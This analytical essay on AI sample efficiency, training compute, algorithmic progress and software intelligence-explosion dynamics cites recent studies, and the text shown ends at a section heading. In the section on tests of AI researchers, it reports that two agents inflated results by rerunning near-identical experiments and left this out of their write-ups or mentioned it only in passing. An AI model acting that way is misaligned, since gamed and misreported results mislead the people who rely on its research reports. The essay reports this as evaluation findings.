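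Others also have to be able to use a finding. The 722 manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) said that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

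Mathematicians can rely on a computer-checked theorem before they understand its proof, so it seems reasonable to count the results with Lean proofs, provided that the formal statements correctly express the intended theorems. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, there are about 150 such discoveries, far more than any person could make in the same time. They may be harder to use outside mathematics. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI presented a proof of how fast any method can multiply large tables of numbers. Training an AI model consists mostly of such multiplications, but whether the method saves time on real chips depends on how well programmers can implement it.

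In board games, learning and discovery can be the same thing. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself, so it generated its own training data. *Limits to Learning* notes that an earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, needed only days to surpass what people had learned about Go over centuries. At first, such a program rediscovers things that good players already know. Once it is better than every person, anything more it learns about the game is new to everyone, so it discovers things as fast as it learns them. But the knowledge is stored in the program's parameters, and people have to study its games to learn it.

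This works because the rules determine the result of every move and who has won, so a program can produce as many correctly scored games as its computing power allows. Mathematics with a proof checker is similar, since developers can train a model on any new proof that passes. Most research has no such rules, so a program can't use them to determine, for example, whether a new drug works. The forum post warns against concluding from Go that AI will surpass people as abruptly in every field.

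### One training run, many copies

A company trains a model only once, so it can spread the training compute over the work of many copies. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 880 times the central estimate of what a human brain performs by age 18. This would be extremely wasteful for a single worker. But if the company runs 880 copies, each copy's share is one childhood's worth of computation, and with a million copies it is about a thousandth of that.

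Training data can also be divided among copies. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens, divided among a million copies, come to 40 million tokens each, or about 30 million words, which is no more than Frank's lower estimate of what a person has heard by age 20. The copies haven't become better learners, and they all lack anything the training failed to teach. But their low sample efficiency no longer means that each worker requires a large amount of data.

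Running the copies takes computation too, at about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter the network activates. With 400 billion active parameters, a budget as large as Grok 4's would generate

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

To convert this into years of work, suppose a researcher thinks at the speed of speech, 200 words a minute, for 2,000 hours a year. That is 24 million words, or 32 million tokens, so the budget would cover about 20 million worker-years. This assumption favors the model, which also has to process everything it reads and may abandon many attempts. If the model needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the total is still 20,000 worker-years.

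Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Finding a result can also be cheap once a model exists. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens to solve all ten problems would cost about $2,000 in total. The estimate excludes training costs, and people worked with the model to turn the solutions into manuscripts.

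None of these figures measures quality. Twenty million years of work by weak researchers might produce nothing, because some ideas occur only to people who understand a problem unusually well. Copies of one model also share the same blind spots. More attempts can make up for a low chance of success, but even a billion won't help if the model would never think of the necessary idea. Someone also has to pick out a correct answer from thousands of wrong ones that may look just as convincing. Without a quick way to check them, more attempts mainly give people more to read. One mathematician told The Verge that he found it overwhelming to go through even the list of abstracts for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which runs to about 40 pages, as Infobae notes.

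Copies can do better if they share what they find. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let groups of agents exchange notes through a shared folder while they worked on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. A group performed as well as four times as many agents working alone. They also asked agents to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Four agents that shared notes got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best single agent. But agents working alone sometimes did better when computation was limited or when they had no clear measure of progress. Much research has no measure as clear as a program's size in bytes.

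Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have debated how much it matters that a model can learn once and then work as many copies. Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant. He says people who expect language models to become capable of any job imagine collecting a huge set of emails and files from successful owners to train the model on, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner learns the trade this way. Byrnes points out that such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist.

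Greenblatt agrees that this differs from how people learn, but doesn't expect the difference to affect the pace of AI progress much. He thinks people would also do better at hard tasks if they built training material for themselves, especially if one person could learn something and then be deployed many times. He also expects that more capable systems won't need special training material for tasks that people manage without it, and thinks running a restaurant is probably one of them.

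Greenblatt's argument is strongest for skills that many copies will use for a long time, such as finding faults in training software. If the training material costs a million dollars and a million copies use it, the cost is one dollar per copy. The argument is weaker for knowledge that only one research project needs, because that project bears the whole cost.

### Where discovery still depends on learning

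Byrnes also doubts that sample efficiency is the right thing to measure, because people often do things nobody has done before, for which there are no examples. Greenblatt replies that we can still compare how well people and AI systems learn from whatever data a task provides, for instance on the job. In research, much of that data comes from experiments.

Running more copies of a model increases the amount of thinking, but not the number of experiments a company can run. If a test takes a week on all of the company's spare chips, a million copies still have to wait a week for the result. A researcher who reaches the right conclusion after 5 such tests will get ten times as many answers from those chips as one who needs 50. Low sample efficiency can therefore slow research directly. However, the sample efficiency that matters here is how well a model learns from results in its prompt, and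 models learn much faster that way than in training.

Researchers also have to choose which experiments are worth running. They need a sense of which ideas are promising, and in a field like AI the promising ideas change within months. A model can read last week's papers, but its sense of what tends to work comes largely from training data that may be a year old. People probably develop much of this sense by watching projects fail, and few failures appear in the papers that models train on.

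Finally, a finding improves the next model only if that model learns to use it, which may require new training data.

### Tests of AI researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on each question for up to six days. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

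| | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

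Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new model failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model.

A shortage of computation doesn't seem to explain these failures, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused. They mainly lacked judgement about what would count as a convincing answer. This might be a failure to learn, since a student who had received the same criticism so many times would probably have tried something else. But the agents may also have understood the criticism and had no better idea, and the test results are consistent with both explanations.

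*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, then compared the results with SDPO. Each model had 3,000 hours of computation on a graphics chip and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

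On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also slowed training, and its share fell to 15% when the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. Anyone using such findings would have to check each one, which reduces the benefit of having more of them.

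Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5 didn't match it either when the researchers gave it the paper. So the models had trouble both coming up with the idea and carrying it out. The test covers only one method, so it can't show how often they would fail on others.

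Agents have done much better on a research problem with a numerical score. Anthropic's researchers set nine of them to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The difference is large, although a week of tuning existing methods is a weak baseline and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

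These findings are compatible if agents need a reliable score to judge their progress. Proof checkers provide one in mathematics, and file size provided one for the agents that shared notes. A score was not enough in Epoch AI's test, however, perhaps because each training run was expensive and luck affected the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, also identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint. Published successes probably make agents look better than they are, because people tend to report successes and not failures, as noted by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

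### When slow learning means slow discovery

Low sample efficiency implies a low rate of discovery when experiments limit progress and more thinking can't replace them. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year. A person who needs 10 experiments for each finding will make 10 findings a year. A model that needs 200 will make one every two years, which is 20 times fewer, however many copies of it are thinking about the results.

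Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because a model can try a proof without waiting for an experiment. AI research falls in between. Checking whether a change makes a small training program faster may take minutes and gives a numerical result. Finding out whether a new method improves the largest models can take weeks on thousands of chips, so researchers can run few such tests. The more often important questions in AI research require tests this large, the more the gap in learning efficiency matters for discovery.

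The 10⁵ ratio between the text that models and people receive describes how a model acquired its general knowledge before any research began, and doesn't predict how many experiments the model will need to answer a new question. To measure how efficiently people and agents learn from experiments, one could give both groups the same background material and number of experiments, then count the correct conclusions each reaches. Kirgis et al. and Epoch AI graded finished projects instead, so their results combine learning from experiments with choosing, running and honestly reporting them.

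## How much room for improvement the human example shows

People probably learn with less computation than the largest models use. If so, the brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, and developers could improve their algorithms a long way without buying more chips. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person reaches adult competence on about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Chips can do what the brain does with about as many FLOP.
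3. Models need far more FLOP than that to perform as well as a person.
4. Therefore better algorithms could bring the training compute for human-level performance down to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. If Grok 4 performed as well as a person, there would be room for at least a 500-fold improvement. (The earlier ratio of 880 covered only the brain's first 18 years, whereas 10²⁴ FLOP covers nearly 32.)

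### The three premises

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is the middle of a wide range. Over a billion seconds, Carlsmith's range of estimates of the brain's computing speed gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap to Grok 4 could be a factor of 5 to 50,000. If imitating each neuron takes a seven-layer network, there is no gap.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation a computer would need to match the brain, so his figure already allows for the move from cells to chips. But it is a count of operations, and doesn't account for how slowly chips handle activity as sparse as the brain's. If a chip ran a brain-like program at a hundredth of the speed at which it trains ordinary models, 10²⁴ FLOP of that program would take as much chip time as 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training. A 500-fold reduction in FLOP would then reduce the chips needed only fivefold.

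Davidson and Houlden point out that evolution shaped the brain's hardware and its way of learning together, whereas an AI system that improves only software has to use existing chips. But chips also have advantages, since they can use the same parameters in several parts of a network and don't limit learning to local information as synapses do.

The 10²⁴ FLOP figure also leaves out evolution. The brain shows that an efficient way of learning exists, but not that researchers can find one with little compute. Cotra estimated that a search as large as the genome would take 10³³ FLOP.

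The third premise is the hardest to assess. Grok 4 can't do everything a person can, so matching a person with its methods would presumably take more than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train it. But it covers more fields than any one person, and a hundred specialists together use about 10²⁶ FLOP by their early thirties, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Companies also choose to use some of the extra computation, training small models for longer because small models are cheaper to run. A model with 400 billion active parameters that wrote 200 words a minute would use about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1/200 of the central estimate for a brain. The human example therefore makes a large improvement in training likely, but a factor of 500 is a very rough guide to its size.

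### From 10²⁴ FLOP to twelve orders of magnitude

In March 2025 Forethought used the human example to make what it called a rough estimate of how far AI software could improve in total. It assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would put GPT-6 at 10²⁹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above a person. It then added 4 to 10 orders for learning more efficiently than a person does, for a total of 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

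Davidson and Houlden, whose work supplied the 4 to 10 orders, published their own total that August. They assume that a future system able to fully automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and, once running, does as much useful work per FLOP as a human expert. These assumptions make its training four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's, which they widen to between two and six because the FLOP figures for both the system and the person are uncertain. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders gives a total of 6 to 16.

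Effective compute, which counts both more chips and better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden therefore treat 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The two estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because both use the same figure for the brain and the same range for improvement beyond it.

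Forethought's assumption of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 looks too high. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and there seems to be no published estimate of its training compute. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the training compute of leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, though Redwood Research guesses that 3.5-fold is more likely in future. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, these rates give 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, which is 35 to 45 times less than the assumed figure. The true figure could be lower still, since Redwood Research noted in May 2025 that most companies didn't seem to have kept any model in service that took much more compute to train than GPT-4.

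Replacing 10²⁹ with the trend figure lowers Forethought's midpoint from 12 orders of magnitude to about 10. On the same trend, companies would reach 10²⁸ FLOP, the figure Davidson and Houlden assume, in the second half of 2027. That makes their assumption more plausible, at least as a guess about the size of training runs. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce a system that can automate AI research.

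### Gains beyond human learning

The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning come from multiplying seven separate gains. The table shows the size and source of each.

| Assumed gain over human learning | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a learner of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | Chinchilla law, extended to the brain |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | Rough estimate from how experts spend their time |
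| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits | 3 to 100 | Guess |
| Combining the genetic advantages of different people | 3 to 10 | Guess, from differences in human ability |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Copies that share information without using language | 3 to 10 | Guess |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude, and the high ends to 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they lowered the upper figure to 10. They say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and call it a "massive remaining uncertainty".

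The largest gain is the only one that comes from a formula, and the formula is a poor fit for the brain. Under the Chinchilla law, the optimal ratio is about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and receives one piece of data a second for 30 years. That is about 10⁹ pieces, or one for every 100,000 synapses. By the Chinchilla ratio, the brain is far too large for its data, and a smaller learner with more data could do as well with much less computation. They report Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that this would reduce computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

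The original Chinchilla constants reproduce this result. They predict that a model with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 10⁹ tokens would have the same error as one with about 350 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the large model takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP and training the small one takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is 34,000 times less. However, the law can't be used to estimate how much the brain would gain from more data. If it described brains, the small model would match a person with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, and no such model comes close.

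Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a quite different law. They still find it plausible that people would benefit from more data, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't support any particular number. This gain would also reduce sample efficiency, since the small model in the calculation needs eight times as much data as the large one. Without this item, the remaining gains multiply to between roughly 700 and 10⁹.

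Davidson and Houlden's gains beyond human learning are increases in what a fixed amount of training compute can achieve. They don't claim that four more orders of magnitude would let someone train a human-level system with 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI has found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about two orders of magnitude in three years, and has found no example of a much larger reduction. But reductions in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance may run out sooner than improvements in performance at a fixed amount of compute, so this record is only weak evidence against gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

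It is also unclear how much an order of magnitude would help. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that it could bring three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability in a profession better. Six orders would then mean about 700 times as many copies, nearly four times as fast and about seven standard deviations better. The evidence includes GPT-4's exam results, which were about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5's. Extending that to abilities no person has ever had is highly speculative, as the essay warns.

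### How fast training becomes more efficient

The human example suggests how far software can improve, and past trends suggest roughly how quickly. Estimates of the yearly gain in compute efficiency vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* compared how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and found a gain of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, put many tests on a common scale, and its main estimate was sixfold a year. As a check, its researchers fitted a line through later models that matched an earlier model's ability with less computation. This gave a central estimate of tenfold, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. They also compared models that took about the same computation but came out at different times.

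The highest estimates measure catching up, which means using less computation to match what another model can already do. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least computation. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in computation a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold.

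| Source | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, expected catch-up over the next year | 20 | 2 to 200 |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60. The top of that range is doubtful. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result comes mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of these models used a lot of computation to make up for poor algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less.

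The lower figures have problems too. Epoch AI notes that companies often tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. One of the statistical models assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. A several-fold gain each year seems likely, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

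If a rate holds steady, the time needed to close a gap is

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

Closing a 500-fold gap with a threefold gain each year would take log 500 ÷ log 3, or about 5.7 years. The table gives the time for the gap between Grok 4 and a person at three assumed brain speeds.

| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Gap | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
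| 10¹⁷ | 5 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 500 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 10¹³ | 50,000 | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |

Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the middle row gives dates from early 2028 to early 2031. Developers could then train a model as capable as Grok 4 on 10²⁴ FLOP, but it still couldn't do everything a person can. Davidson and Houlden imagine a system that takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and can automate AI research. At the same rates, developers could train that system on 10²⁴ FLOP 4 to 8.4 years after someone first builds it. Companies also tend to use efficiency gains to make better models rather than to reduce training compute, so their largest training runs could move further from 10²⁴ FLOP even while their methods improve.

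### Better data and larger scale

These calculations treat the trend as a steady improvement in algorithms, but much of it may have other causes. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain by changes in design alone, because the two models aren't that different.

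Better training data is one explanation. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that recent improvements to network design have had little effect compared with better data. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's ability with about 3% of its training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the measured gain comes from that omission.

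*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Patel's site, describes an experiment that separated the effects of better text and better training methods. The researchers took published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Replacing 2019 text with 2025 text improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while replacing GPT-2's methods with those of OLMo 2, an open model, improved it 3.7-fold.

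The two gains overlapped. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate improvements (12 × 3.7). At that rate, closing a 500-fold gap would take nearly 14 years.

That is probably too pessimistic for leading models. The experiment covered only pretraining, and many improvements to network design help only in large models or with long texts. Some matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text, because they have less room to store what they learn. But most of the newer collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text indefinitely.

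Scale is the other explanation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from those years in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From other research, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than a further tenfold gain.

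Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers. The other was the better balance between parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended with the Chinchilla law. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes shows how such changes can distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose transformers have a certain advantage over LSTMs at 2018 scale and ten times that advantage at 2025 scale. The usual method would then give a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

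Using results from Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that efficiency grew about 2.2-fold a year for models trained on 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a 500-fold gap would close in nearly eight years. However, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2.2-fold figure depends on extrapolating their results by five orders of magnitude.

DeepSeek-V3 fits the same pattern. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's most effective innovations were those that work best at large scale.

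None of this reduces the room for improvement that the brain suggests, because many companies can already afford 10²⁴ FLOP. But if part of the past gain came from larger training runs, that part would stop when the runs stopped growing, and the software-only progress that Forethought describes might be slower than the trend suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much more is possible.

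### Whether models need less data than before

The trends above are all in compute efficiency, which can improve without a gain in sample efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that new image recognition algorithms mainly let researchers get the same performance from less computation, and seldom from less data.

For language models the evidence is mixed. When Epoch AI's researchers tried to divide the gain between needing less data and needing fewer parameters, they attributed more of it to needing less data, but small changes to their method sometimes reversed the result. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a reason to doubt that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. The best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them,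 but they can't see the details of how its developer trained it. If those details were the main source of progress, the essay argues, catching up would take longer. This is suggestive, but methods can also spread quickly because researchers change jobs and publish papers.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. If a model reaches the same score on a tenth of the text because someone has removed the low-quality material, its sample efficiency has risen. But by Chollet's measure, the learner may be no better than before, because the removed text contained little relevant information. A person's 200 million words aren't carefully selected, so filtering can narrow the gap in tokens without making a model learn more like a person.

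Sample efficiency has improved where researchers have worked on it directly, as the BabyLM winners and EfficientZero V2 show. But leading models still train on more text each year. There is no good estimate of how fast sample efficiency is improving, so nobody can calculate when the 10⁵-fold gap in text will close.

### One new method on one chip

Byrnes expects the gap to close suddenly. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* revisits an older scenario, which its subtitle calls "Brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes thinks language models won't reach that level. He expects researchers to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. It would not rely on training data for its abilities, and it could start from random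 parameters and reach human level with very little computation.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* puts the brain's computation at no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and therefore considers one gaming graphics card probably enough to run human-level AI. It acknowledges the opposing view that the first such AI will barely reach human level on the world's largest computers, however efficient later versions become.

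Byrnes expects a new method to become powerful almost at once because of how he thinks machine learning generally progresses. In his view, once researchers know what they are trying to do, they soon come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, which would leave little room for slow improvement after the method's discovery. Others think there are always many more improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

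He finds support in the history of language models. By his estimate, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He also considers nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2 for about $73 instead of $43,000. That is 600 times cheaper after seven years, and he suggests it could break down as follows:

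600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)

Slow progress in algorithms is thus an argument for a sudden jump later. Byrnes calls this weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model. His division of the 600 is also a guess, though *Pretraining progress is mostly data* independently found a larger gain from data than from algorithms.

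Running a system on one card is much easier than training it there. A card that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take 18 years to do the computation of an 18-year childhood at Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, and 180 years at Carlsmith's central estimate. If a good program needs a hundred times less than the upper bound, as Byrnes guesses, the time falls to about two months. A sudden jump on a single card therefore depends on that guess. Even at the upper bound, a thousand cards could do the computation in a week if the work can be divided among them.

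One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook simple ideas for a long time, but far more researchers are looking for better learning algorithms than ever worked on suitcase design.

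Another objection is that the known ways to learn from less data, such as the repeated passes and ensembles that Kim and colleagues used, all take more computation. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) analyses mathematically how to spend extra computation on a fixed amount of data. In this theory, the avoidable error falls as a power of the computation, and the number of models in the ensemble should grow at least as fast as the training time of each. If human-level sample efficiency comes from methods like these, the companies with the most chips will probably reach it first, and gradually.

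The brain partly supports this objection, since by the central estimate it too uses a lot of computation on little data. But its total is still 500 times less than Grok 4's. Learning from little data therefore needn't take more computation than companies already use, and the known methods don't rule out an undiscovered one that needs less data and less computation. Still, nobody has yet found a method that saves large amounts of both, which makes Byrnes's forecast look less likely.

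Yarrow Bouchard draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. Bouchard agrees with Byrnes that larger language models won't reach general intelligence, but thinks that what is missing is far away. A professional StarCraft player who had practised 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have played for 23 years. By the higher estimate, AlphaStar trained for 60,000 years, more than 2,500 times as long. Bouchard argues that developers can't make up such a difference with more data, because many skills leave few records. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions. Bouchard also argues that other skills, including AI research, change faster than a slow learner can follow. Bouchard therefore thinks AI can't overcome slow learning by automating research, and puts the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000.

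Part of this case is out of date. Bouchard wrote in late 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That claim is hard to maintain after the computer-checked proofs OpenAI released in October 2026, even if some of them turn out not to prove what OpenAI announced. Models have also learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people, so slow learning in training doesn't always mean slow adaptation afterwards. The point about missing records is stronger, because fields such as psychotherapy have no equivalent of a proof checker for a model to practise against.

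The gap is poor evidence about the timing in either forecast. It suggests that a better way of learning exists, but a 500-fold gap could remain for decades or disappear after one discovery. Bouchard concedes that someone could find the missing knowledge soon, but sees no particular reason to expect that. Byrnes's efficiency argument is about how fast AI would improve after the discovery, not when it will happen.

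## Whether the need for data slows self-improvement

AI companies use their models to help develop better ones. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress could accelerate even without new chips. But models need far more examples than people do to learn most things, and nobody can supply examples of techniques that don't exist yet. The need for data could therefore weaken this feedback loop or keep it from starting.

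### When each improvement speeds up the next

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

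A number called r measures which of these effects is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research work done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research input quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, the input has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

In general, efficiency doubles when total research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers share it:

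time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table shows how long each doubling takes, in months, if the first takes six.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 6 | 9.5 | 15 | 24 | 38 | 86 years |

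If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, causing a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Real research can't speed up this smoothly, because companies have to train each improved model before it can help. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training can take months, but think more efficient methods could shorten it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time rapidly approaches zero, though it can still be faster than exponential otherwise.

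To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. They assumed that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and about four for running them. They measured effort by the number of human researchers. Efficiency seemed to be growing faster, so they concluded that r is probably above 1. But estimates of efficiency growth differ widely, which makes r just as uncertain.

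### The case for a brake

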